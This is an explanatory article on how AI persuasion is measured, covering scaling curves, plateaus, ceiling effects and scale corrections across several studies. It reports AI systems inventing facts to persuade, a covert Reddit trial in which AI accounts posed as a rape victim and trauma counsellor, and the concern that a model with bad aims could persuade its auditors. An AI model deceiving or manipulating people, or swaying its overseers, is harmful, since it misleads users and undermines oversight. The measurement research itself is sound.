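# Human limits on measured AI persuasion, manipulation and deception

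## Persuasion curves and the meaning of a plateau

To study AI persuasion, researchers measure how far a language model can change what people believe or do. They show volunteers the model's words, ask what they think, and compare their answers with those of people who encountered a different persuader or none. A computer can score most other tests of AI ability, such as exams or programming tasks, but it has no answer key for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues pointed out in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) that the only reliable measure is a change in the attitudes of real people. Every score therefore depends on the people and the questionnaire as well as on the model.

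That study found almost no gain from larger models. With a single short written message, the leading models of early 2024 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Yet *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI was beating elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in live text conversation. Both results can be true, because the later study compared newer models with people, in a different format, rather than comparing models with each other. Still, anyone who had read the plateau as a general limit on AI persuasion would have made a poor forecast. A curve can flatten because the models have stopped improving, because people's views will shift only so far, or because the questionnaire can't record a larger shift, and it looks the same in each case.

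### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The persuader is the model or person trying to change a view or an action, and the listener is the person on the receiving end. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, and deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. A chatbot selling a savings plan uses rational persuasion if it sets out the fees, manipulation if it plays on a customer's fear of a poor old age until the customer stops comparing plans, and deception if it invents last year's return.

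A change of opinion does not show whether the listener met a fair argument, a trick, or both. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", avoiding the word "manipulative", and count manipulative cues in the model's messages separately. Some deception tests instead measure whether people notice a lie. The chance level on such a test is the score a person would get by guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers.

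Safety researchers have several reasons to care about these scores. Cheap, effective persuasion would help people who run scams or political influence campaigns. In the debate study, Hackenburg and colleagues add that a model with bad aims could win over the people auditing it. The European Union's AI Act also bans some manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* that there was so far little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, but that this might change, which was a reason to study the mechanism early.

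Researchers plot persuasion scores for many models to predict how persuasive future models will be. Some AI companies have set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. A company that can predict when its models will reach a threshold has time to prepare. The shape of the curve also helps show who would benefit. If persuasiveness rises steeply with model size, the advantage goes to the few organisations that can build the largest models, but if cheap extra training raises it as much, almost anyone could gain that advantage.

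### How researchers draw the curve

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest example, with three experiments on 76,977 British adults. Its graph orders 17 models along the horizontal axis by effective compute, an estimate of the computation used in pre-training, the first and general stage of a model's training. For open models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learned from). The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and learned from 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, Grok-3, is estimated at about 4.6 × 10²⁶, more than 60,000 times as many. The Grok-3 estimate comes from outside the company because the makers of closed models do not publish these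 numbers, so the horizontal positions of some of the most interesting points on the graph are uncertain.

Besides size, models differ in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves in use. Companies do it differently and keep most of the details secret. The researchers therefore gave their open models identical post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that any difference among those models would come from scale. They could not do this for the closed models. The single-message study took a similar precaution but measured size by parameter count, so the two studies' horizontal axes show different quantities.

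The vertical axis takes more work. Each participant rated agreement with three statements about one political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and wrote a few lines of explanation. A computer then assigned participants at random, some to a model with instructions to persuade them and some to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations ran for two to ten turns. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again. The persuasive effect is the average difference in agreement between the people who met the persuader and the control group, in percentage points. In practice the researchers estimate it with a regression:

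final answer = a + (effect × met the persuader) + (b × starting answer) + error

where "met the persuader" is 1 or 0. If the persuaded group finishes at 60 on average and an otherwise similar control group at 52, the effect is 8 points, even if both groups began at 50. The two points by which the control group drifted have nothing to do with the persuader.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, and each listener's starting answer makes it more precise. The starting answer also shows the listener's headroom, the distance between that answer and the end of the scale. The single-message study measured opinions only once, after the message. Its average effects are still sound, but each reader's headroom is unknown.

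Studies do not always report effects in the same unit. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) converted answers on a five-point scale to support or no support. Their average effect of 0.203 on an immigration question means that the share of supporters was about 20 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. This differs from an average shift of 20 points on a 0–100 scale, which would also count moves from strong to mild opposition.

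With an effect for every model, the researchers fit a line of the form

effect = a + b × log₁₀(effective compute)

and in the *Levers* experiments b came out at 1.59, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Ten times the computation went with about a point and a half more persuasion. A more flexible curve predicted the results no better than the straight line did.

The logarithmic axis makes such a graph easy to misread. The line is straight when each step along the axis means ten times more computation. On an ordinary axis the same line bends over, because each further 1.59 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. This bend alone is not a plateau. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where a better or larger model no longer scores clearly higher, and it is flat on the logarithmic axis too.

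Each point on the graph has sampling error. In the debate contest, about a thousand conversations per group of human persuaders gave intervals roughly three points wide. With samples of that size, a real one-point difference between two models would usually go undetected, and a slow climb could look like a plateau.

### From skill to score

A gain in persuasive skill has to survive several steps before it reaches a results table. Psychologists have long broken persuasion up in this way. William McGuire's model, which Zhao, Toronjo and colleagues summarise in *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* (2022), begins with reception: the listener has to come across the message, attend to it and understand it. Only then can the listener yield, by changing an attitude and perhaps later acting on it. An AI experiment adds a step at each end, because the model must turn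 its skill into a message and the listener must turn a changed view into an answer:

model skill → message → what the listener reads → what the listener accepts → the answer given

Any of these links can limit measured persuasion. The message may be too short to show what a strong model can do. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues thought it plausible that larger models had persuasive abilities that a 200-word text could not bring out. A model can also write faster than people read, and an argument they skim past has no effect. The arguments they do read may conflict with a settled conviction. The *Levers* paper mentions influential theories on which there are "hard psychological limits" to how far anyone can persuade people, though it leaves open whether those theories are right. Finally, the answer scale can cap the measured change. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100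 can move up by only five points, however completely they change their mind.

Each arrow in the chain is a function that turns one quantity into the next, so by the chain rule, the slope of the score against skill is the product of the four links' slopes. If any one of them is zero, the score stays flat as skill rises, however steep the other three are. A flat score alone is not enough to identify which slope is zero, and fixing one link leaves the score flat if another link's slope is still zero.

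Measuring the steps between a model's message and a change in opinion can help locate the cause of a plateau. In the debate study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations and asked listeners how much they felt they had learned, as well as their opinion. If the number of claims kept rising from model to model while the change in opinion stayed the same, the limit would lie somewhere after the model produced its message.

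### Three explanations for a flat curve

A plateau in a persuasion curve has three possible explanations. Larger models may no longer be more skilled at persuading, or may have nothing better to say even when the format would let them say it. Listeners may be able to take in or accept only so much. Or the test may be the limit, because its format cuts the message short or its scale restricts how much persuasion an answer can show. A test limit creates a ceiling, the highest score that a given test can produce with given listeners, however good the persuader is.

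A ceiling can hide large differences in skill, as an invented example shows. Four models, A to D, would move any listener by 5, 10, 20 and 40 points if the scale had no upper limit, so each is twice as skilled as the one before. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and half of the listeners start at 88 and half at 92, which leaves an average of 10 points to gain. Model A moves everyone by 5. Model B moves the listeners who started at 88 by 10, but those who started at 92 can rise only 8, so its average is 9. Models C and D both move everyone to 100 and score 10. Model D therefore scores only twice as high as model A, although it is eight times as skilled.

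In the example, the curve bends gently at model B even though each listener moves freely until reaching 100 and then stops abruptly. The bend is gentle only because the curve averages people with different headroom. A smooth levelling-off is therefore poor evidence of a gradual limit in people or in models.

Other explanations fit the same four scores. Suppose the listeners start at 50, with plenty of room to move, but half of them will never shift by more than 8 points on this subject and the other half by no more than 12. Models that would shift listeners without such limits by 5, 10, 20 and 40 points would again score 5, 9, 10 and 10. Another possibility is that skill never doubled, the larger models write no better than model C, and the scores reflect what the four models can do. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations only by changing the listeners or the test.

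| Where the limit lies (invented figures) | Published curve | New listeners: same starting answers, no personal stopping point | Same listeners, scale with more room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5, 9, 10, 10 | 5, 9, 10, 10 | 5, 9, 10, 10 |
| Listener | 5, 9, 10, 10 | 5, 10, 20, 40 | 5, 9, 10, 10 |
| Test | 5, 9, 10, 10 | 5, 9, 10, 10 | 5, 10, 20, 40 |

The condition about starting answers is easy to overlook. If the new listeners started at 40 rather than around 90, the curve would rise even if the plateau came from a limit of the test, because their answers would have more room to increase. An experimenter might then wrongly attribute the change to the listeners' open-mindedness.

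Real listeners also differ in how strongly they respond, so if the models are the limit, a new group of people could shift the whole curve up or down, but Models C and D would still tie. To break that tie, the experimenter has to change the persuader, by training the model differently or using another persuader. If any persuader, human or machine, scored 15 with the original listeners and scale, then neither the listeners nor the scale had been holding the score at 10.

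More than one limit can apply at once. Suppose the listeners near the top of the scale in the first version of the example would also move no more than 15 points each. On a scale with more room, the curve becomes 5, 10, 15, 15. It rises past the old ceiling, then flattens again because the listeners have reached their own limit.

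## Tests that use a single written message

A static message is a fixed text that the reader sees once and cannot answer. Most early studies of AI persuasion used static messages, which resemble the posts, leaflets and emails of a real campaign. Everyone who reads a given message gets the same words.

### A rising curve in 2024

*Measuring model persuasiveness*, from the AI company Anthropic, compared several generations of the company's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic chose 28 subjects on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Human volunteers and five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for the 56 claims. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated the claim again.

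Each generation of models shifted readers' views more than the one before, among both the small, cheap models and the large ones. Human writers shifted views the most on average, but their lead over the newest model, Claude 3 Opus, was not statistically significant.

The results looked like the lower part of a rising curve, but the evidence was thin. Only three people rated each argument, and most readers moved by one point or not at all. A new generation of models can also differ from the last in size, data and training, so nobody can tell from the trend which of them helped.

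Measuring the effect of model size takes one experiment that tests many models with the same readers, issues and instructions. Combining separate studies does not isolate that effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes 82% of the variation between studies to the model, the design of the conversation and the subject matter. It also estimates that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than the newer Claude 3 models, but that ranking means little because there are only 12 results to divide among so many factors.

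### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

Hackenburg and colleagues ran that experiment in April and May 2024 and published it in *PNAS* in 2025. They trained 22 open models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions. They added two leading closed models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The sizes of these two are secret, so the researchers assumed a deliberately low 300 billion parameters.

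Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and the electoral college. About 75% of the 25,982 American adults who took part read one of these 720 messages, about 5% read a message by a human researcher, and about 20% read no message. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy on a 0–100 scale.

A message from a model of average size had a persuasive effect of 5.77 points. The fitted line was

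effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

with a 95% interval for the slope from 0.65 to 1.87. Doubling a model's size therefore went with a gain of about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase with about 2.9.

On that line, a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points, yet Claude 3 Opus did not significantly beat Qwen1.5-7B. Either the trend flattens before the largest models, or the small model scored high by chance. Chance is plausible because each of the smallest models had only about 350 readers, compared with roughly 2,400 for each of the two leading ones. If answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, an average over 350 people has a margin of error of about three points.

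To examine the flattening, the researchers fitted five types of curve to the readers' answers. They compared the curves by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). They also left out one language model at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the omitted model's score.

| Curve | At very large sizes | AIC above the best curve | Average error for a left-out model |
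|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | levels off | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | levels off | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | keeps rising | 9.4 | 1.47 |
| Power law | keeps rising | 11.3 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | levels off | 95.4 | 3.17 |

The best-fitting curve, a log-logistic, predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than a model with 300 billion. For a model with 30 trillion, it predicts a gain of 1.25 points over the same baseline, while a power law predicts perhaps 5 points and the slope of 1.26 gives 5.8. The log-logistic and power-law predictions at 30 trillion thus differ by almost four points, although the two curves' errors on existing models differ by about a tenth of a point.

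Hackenburg and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory. The data favour a plateau, but a slow rise is still possible. The case for a plateau is stronger if the closed models have 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest.

### Task completion

The researchers also investigated why larger models did better. Task completion, a crude measure, significantly predicted a message's persuasiveness, while its length, vocabulary, reading level, and share of moral and emotional words did not. A message earns one task completion point each for having mostly correct spelling and grammar, staying on the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side.

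Two researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the full set. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3.

Small models often wrote garbled text or drifted off the subject, while the two leading models had the top task completion score of 3. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. If larger models were more persuasive only because they completed the task more reliably, one would expect persuasiveness to level off, because the best models already completed it every time.

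Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) took this view more firmly in an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, where they wrote that model size appeared to help only to the extent that it improved task completion. In the journal version, they call task completion a "potential mediator" and caution that the inference is tentative. They did not randomly assign task completion, so it may stand in for some other ability that grows with size, such as choosing a good argument.

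### No more skill, or no room to show it?

The top score for task completion is easy to reach. A dull but competent paragraph gets 3 points, the same as an excellent speech would. The measure helps explain why very small models fail, but it can't distinguish between two models that both write sensibly.

The plateau could therefore mean that the leading models of early 2024 were no more skilled at persuasion than a decent small model. Or they may have been more skilled but unable to use that skill in a 200-word message to a stranger whose beliefs they did not know and whose objections they could not answer.

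The human-written messages provide one check because they come from a different kind of persuader. They were taken from an earlier experiment, where they had been persuasive, and they did about as well as the messages from the leading models. A limit in the format or the readers would produce this result. But there were only ten human messages, written by researchers, so perhaps the humans and the models just had similar skill.

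Other results are evidence against a hard limit on how persuasive a 200-word message can be. After adjusting for model size and issue, the standard deviation in persuasiveness was 3.42 points between individual messages, compared with 0.98 between models. A model that could reliably write the more persuasive messages would have scored above the plateau. Failed messages from small models probably account for part of the variation between messages, so competent messages have less room for improvement than the 3.42 figure suggests.

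Hackenburg and colleagues also found that messages about veterans' healthcare moved readers much further than messages about affirmative action, and that increasing model size helped more on veterans' healthcare. The word limit was the same for both issues, so it can't be the only thing that determines how far messages move readers. The researchers had also chosen issues on which the average Democrat and the average Republican held moderate views, which makes it less likely that persuasion leveled off because readers had reached the end of the answer scale.

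Anthropic gave its models four kinds of instruction, and the one that allowed them to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall. The arguments were all about the same length, so the honest ones had not reached the limit of how persuasive 250 words can be.

Tests can give a model more room to persuade by letting the reader respond. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages designed to make people think were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This weighs against the idea that tests with static messages greatly underestimate models' persuasive skill, at least for the models in the study.

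A direct test would vary both message length and model size. If a large model's lead over a small one grew when both wrote 1,000 words, the short format would be a likely cause of the plateau. The *PNAS* study kept the length fixed. Its results suggest that general-purpose models, when simply told to persuade, wrote messages less persuasive than the format allows, and that making the models larger did little to change this. Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling at about 12 points across issues and note that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

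### Rating AI arguments against human ones

Some tests have raters score how persuasive AI and human arguments are, instead of measuring opinions. The result is the model's rank against people.

OpenAI built a test of this kind from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a safety document from September 2024, the company collected old posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models write replies to the same posts. Raters scored the replies from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings. A model's "percentile" is the probability that a random reply from the model is rated higher than a random human reply.

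GPT-3.5 scored 50 and GPT-4o scored 78. Two versions of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 76 and 82. OpenAI then switched to a newer GPT-4o and the final o1-preview, and in December its *o1 system card* (2024) put GPT-4o and the o1 models between 80 and 90. The following month, its *o3-mini system card* gave the same range for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. No model was clearly above the 95th percentile, OpenAI's threshold for superhuman performance.

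This resembles a plateau, but a percentile cannot pass 100 and has to flatten as it gets close. Suppose that ratings of AI and human replies follow bell curves with the same spread. Then

percentile = 100 × Φ(lead ÷ √2)

where the lead is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. GPT-4o's score of 78 implies a lead of about 1.1 standard deviations. A model with twice that lead would score 94, and one with three times the lead would score 99. Equal improvements in the writing thus add 16 points and then only 5.

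The 1–5 rating scale can further lower the highest percentile a model can reach. If one in ten human replies got a 5, a model that always got a 5 would tie with that reply and outscore the other nine. Its percentile under OpenAI's definition would be 90, however good its arguments were.

OpenAI also ran a test without this ceiling. People chose between short political messages from two models, so a model that kept improving could keep beating its predecessors. In September, the better of the two o1-preview versions beat GPT-4o about 54% of the time. By December, the updated GPT-4o was ahead of all the o1 models, and o1 won only 47.1% of its comparisons. A month later, OpenAI reported o1 ahead again with 53.3%. The newer models had no stable lead here either, so the percentile scale can't fully explain the flat scores, though the raters were still judging only short posts.

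Both tests measure how good an argument seems. A rater who gives a reply 5 out of 5 may have agreed with it from the start, or may admire it without changing their mind. On the forum, people award a delta to acknowledge that a comment has changed their own view.

### The covert trial on ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI replies on the live forum and counted the deltas. Their preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system that drafted 16 replies to each post. A language model chose the best draft in a knockout tournament, a researcher checked it for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it.

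The system's generic version, which used three models and was given only the post, won a delta for 16.8% of its replies. The rate was 18.0% when the system was also given personal details that a model had inferred from the poster's history. It was 9.0% for a model that the researchers had trained on past delta-winning comments. The human baseline was 2.7%.

The comparison with humans is weak, though the differences are striking. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions but not to a human group. They also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they commented on because the posts had been deleted. This would bias the rates if people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts.

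None of the forum's users had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication because it considered the study valuable and its risks minimal. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the ethics committee had recommended changes to the study, but its decisions were not binding. The researchers later decided not to publish.

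The false identities also make the result harder to interpret. Readers may give extra weight to an argument from someone who claims personal experience of the topic, so some of the deltas may reflect successful deception more than strong arguments.

The write-up places the generic version at the 98th percentile of users, meaning that about 98% of regular commenters won deltas less often than the system did. This figure is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, because OpenAI compared individual replies, while the Zurich team compared success rates over many replies.

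The Zurich result shows how much this matters when it is converted to a comparison of single replies. AI replies won a delta 16.8% of the time, and human replies 2.7%. If one of each is drawn at random and their outcomes are independent, there is about a 16% chance that only the AI reply wins a delta and about a 2% chance that only the human reply does. The other 81% or so of pairs are ties, nearly all because neither reply wins one. Counting each tie as half a win gives the AI a score of 57, well below GPT-4o's 78.

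The two tests are still not equivalent after that conversion. OpenAI's raters judged arguments against someone else's opinion, and its human baseline consisted of replies that had already been persuasive. The Zurich baseline included ordinary direct replies, most of which changed nobody's mind. The Zurich persuader was also a system for writing and selecting replies, whereas OpenAI tested individual models. The difference between 78 and 98 therefore does not measure progress or how much more persuasive AI is on a live forum.

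### Predicting which reply worked

Some newer single-message tests need no new readers because they use decisions that people have already made. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) took 200 ChangeMyView threads, each with one human reply that had won a delta and one that had not, and asked models to identify the successful reply. This tests whether a model can recognise persuasive writing, not whether it can produce it.

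Larger models generally did better, up to a point. Alibaba's Qwen models scored 64% with 4 billion parameters, 75% with 35 billion and 76% with 397 billion, the highest score of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 71%. Always choosing the longer reply scored 65.5%. The best of three human volunteers scored 75%, but on only 20 threads.

With 200 threads, each model's score has a margin of error of about six points, so the benchmark does not reliably distinguish between the best models it covers. It does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

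Resistance to persuasion cannot explain why scores level off between the two larger Qwen models, because the test does not involve persuading anyone. Extra size may no longer improve this kind of judgement. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%, since a poster's decision to award a delta can depend on things that do not appear in the thread.

A system that can recognise its most persuasive draft can take advantage of the large differences between messages, as the Zurich system tried to do. In 2024 Anthropic found that its models' ratings of arguments did not correlate well with human judgements. The best score that Zamani and colleagues report is about ten points above the score from picking the longer reply, so some models can now make useful choices between drafts, though they would still often choose wrongly.

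## Answer scales and the room left to move

A longer message does little for a persuader whose listener already agrees. On a 0–100 scale, someone who answers 80 before a conversation can rise by at most 20 points. One way to allow for this is to divide each listener's movement by their headroom:

share of headroom used = (after − before) / (100 − before)

A move from 80 to 90 and a move from 50 to 75 each use half of the headroom, although the second is two and a half times as large in points. The formula assumes that 100 means full agreement with the persuader, so if the persuader argues against a statement, the analyst has to reverse the scale first.

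The formula works badly for listeners who start near the top of the scale. A listener who moves from 98 to 96 gets a score of −100%, and one who starts at 100 has no score, because the headroom is zero. Dividing a group's average effect by its average headroom is safer.

### Equal pushes in log-odds

A persuader's score can shrink long before all listeners reach the end of the scale. Suppose a question has only two answers, support or oppose, and 80% of a group already support the policy. A persuader arguing for the policy can win over only the other 20%, and many of them may be far from changing sides.

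Statisticians often describe such a group by its odds, the share who support the policy divided by the share who don't. At 80% support the odds are 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share in support. They are 0 at 50% support, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%, and they have no upper limit. If a persuader adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a group at 80%, the new value is 1.89, which converts back to 86.8%. The same push has very different effects elsewhere on the scale:

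| Support before | Support after a push of 0.5 | Gain in points | Share of headroom used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 3% |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 34% |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 38% |

If log-odds are the right measure of persuasive force, a persuader who raises agreement from 95% to 96.9% is as strong as one who raises it from 50% to 62.2%.

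The two corrections give different predictions for opponents. The strongest opponents would move furthest on the answer scale if everyone moved by the same share of their headroom, but hardly at all if everyone moved by the same amount in log-odds. The log-odds correction makes sense if people change sides when a hidden opinion crosses a threshold, because a lopsided group has few members near that threshold.

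Analysts can also apply log-odds to one person's rating, treating an answer of 80 as 0.8. This magnifies small differences near the ends of the scale. A move from 98 to 99 is a change of 0.70 in log-odds, about 18 times as much as a move from 50 to 51. An answer of 100 has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with something like 99.5, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

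### Odds ratios and censored answers

Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65. This multiplier is called an odds ratio, and some manipulation trials use it to report their results. Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio of 1.65 to mean that people became 65% more likely to agree. In the table, support became 24% more common in the group that started at 50%, and only 2% more common in the group that started at 95%.

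In the debate study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of listeners who at first opposed the persuader's position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. AI converted opponents at twice the rate of the least successful human group, but the odds ratio for the same comparison is 2.9.

An odds ratio also depends on how divided the audience is. Suppose half of the listeners have a 20% chance of agreeing and the other half have an 80% chance. A push of 0.5 in log-odds multiplies each listener's odds of agreeing by 1.65, but overall agreement rises from 50% to 58%, an odds ratio of only 1.38. The same push would produce a higher odds ratio in a more uniform audience.

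Another approach is to treat answers at either end of the scale as censored, meaning that the person's actual opinion may lie beyond the answer they gave. Someone who marks 100 might have marked 120 on a longer scale. The tobit model, a standard method for such data, applies the same regression as an ordinary persuasion study to this hidden opinion instead of the marked answer.

The recorded answer equals the hidden opinion when that opinion is between 0 and 100, and otherwise equals the nearer end of the scale. The errors follow a bell curve. The estimated effect is the one that makes the recorded answers most probable. For each answer of 100, the calculation uses the probability that the hidden opinion was 100 or more.

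Suppose hidden opinions average 80 in the control group and 90 in the persuaded group, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. About 16% of the control group and 31% of the persuaded group would mark 100. The recorded averages would be 78.3 and 86.0, so a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 7.7. A tobit model would recover the 10-point effect.

The correction depends on a part of the bell curve that nobody can observe. If people who mark 100 agree completely and have nothing stronger to express, the effect really is 7.7 points, yet the recorded answers would be the same as if the correction were right. Averaging several questions can also hide censoring, because a listener who answers 100, 100 and 70 averages 90 even though two of the three answers are at the limit.

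### Effects by starting opinion

In the debate study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among listeners at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the lead may differ partly because people who already agreed had less room to change.

How much of the difference room can explain depends on how room is defined. Suppose the two percentiles were at 30 and 70 on the scale. If the lead were a fixed share of the room left, it would fall from 8.7 to 3.7 points, which matches the observed drop. If everyone moved by 0.5 in log-odds, the gains would be 11.4 points at 30 and 9.4 at 70, a much smaller drop. If people moved freely until they reached 100, the scale would hardly matter, because a listener at 70 has 30 points left and AI's average effect was about 13.

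A good fit to the headroom formula is also weaker evidence than it looks, because listeners might respond to an argument by moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the persuader's position. If that position is at 100, they would use a constant share of their headroom because of how they combine opinions, not because the end of the scale stopped them.

Some of the pattern can even appear without any persuasion. In the second *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted this line to conversations with two Llama models, here for the versions without extra persuasion training:

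after = 19.6 + 0.79 × before

If every listener had used 21% of their headroom, the line would be 21 + 0.79 × before, which is very close to the fitted line. But this regression left out the control group. People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, so unusually high first answers tend to come down and unusually low ones to go up. This regression to the mean makes the line flatter whether or not anyone was persuaded. On the fitted line, listeners who began at 100 finished at 98.6. The comparison between AI and human persuaders largely avoids the problem because both groups of listeners should drift in the same way.

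The *Levers* experiments also show larger effects among people who initially disagreed. Across all conversations, participants moved by 9.4 points on average, and those who initially disagreed moved by 15.2. In the 500 conversations that an algorithm predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, its training, its instructions and its use of personal data, the averages were 15.9 and 26.1 (the latter was 26.5 in an earlier version of the paper).

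These four numbers allow a rough test for a hard ceiling. If many supporters had run out of room, the effect of a stronger persuader should have grown much more among opponents than among listeners as a whole. Instead, both effects were about 70% larger in the most persuasive conversations. That would be expected if each listener moved through a larger share of the room they had left, or if opponents were easier to move. The test is rough because the opponents' figure comes from only some of the 500 conversations.

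### Why opponents might move further

Opponents of a position may hear more arguments that are new to them than supporters do. Someone who already supports assisted suicide, for example, has probably heard the main arguments for it, while an opponent may not have. In the debate study, AI's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Having less room to move up the agreement scale could explain this difference only if the better-informed listeners also agreed more at the start.

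Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which new information moved people by similar amounts whatever they believed beforehand. Those results are consistent with supporters moving less either because their answers have less room to rise or because the information is less often new to them.

Resistance should make people who start further from the persuader's position move less. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that those who began closer to that position felt less anger and argued back less. But opponents in the *Levers* experiments moved further than the average listener, so if they were similarly resistant, extra room on the answer scale or new information outweighed their resistance.

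Having a lot of room to move does not guarantee a large effect. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points in related research on a ballot measure that divided voters less along party lines. Both groups started on the opposing side, so both had a lot of room to move.

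The obvious explanation is that people hold on more tightly to their choice of president. Log-odds, however, can make the two results look equal. An increase of 0.62 in log-odds takes one person from 5 to 8.9 and another from 30 to 44.3, gains of 3.9 and 14.3 points. If the Trump voters started near 5 and the sceptics near 30, an analyst using log-odds would conclude that the chatbots had been about equally persuasive. But a person at 5 has room to move to 20, so the log-odds correction could hide a real difference in how open the listeners were.

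### Choosing issues with moderate support

To avoid ceiling and floor effects, researchers usually pick issues that the public neither strongly supports nor strongly opposes. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for the ten issues in the first round of conversations in the *Levers* experiments. They did not do it for the 697 issues they used later, on which the 15.9- and 26.1-point estimates are based.

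Listeners can start near the ends of a scale even when their average is in the middle. If half start at 10 and half at 90 on a 0-to-100 scale, the average is 50. A persuader who could move anyone by 20 points, with enough room on the scale, would take the first half to 30 but the second half only to 100, for an average gain of 15. Researchers need to check the spread of starting answers as well as their average.

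Testing issues on which people give middling answers leaves more room for opinions to move, but it can also make AI look more persuasive than it would be on the questions people care about most. People often give middling answers because they haven't thought much about a subject, and they may be unusually willing to accept an argument about it. The *Levers* experiments showed little sign that either a lack of room or this greater willingness affected the results for GPT-4o, whose effect was 8.8 points on the ten moderate issues and 9.0 on the wider set.

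The persuader can also argue against each person's existing view, so that everyone has room to move. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) included such a test with 1,406 people, alongside its main study of covert persuasion. One open conversation with an AI assistant moved them by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the four-point distance between its ends. Someone who started at 2 could still move up three points. However, this result describes only people who disagree with the persuader, so it isn't comparable with an average that includes supporters.

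### Could the scale cause the published plateaus?

The limits of the answer scale probably don't explain the main plateaus in opinion change. The *Levers* curve was roughly flat among models that companies had post-trained themselves, and the most direct evidence comes from two versions of GPT-4o in that group. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive on the same answer scale, though the two were thought to be the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were thought to be considerably larger. The scale therefore had room for those larger models to score higher if they had been more persuasive.

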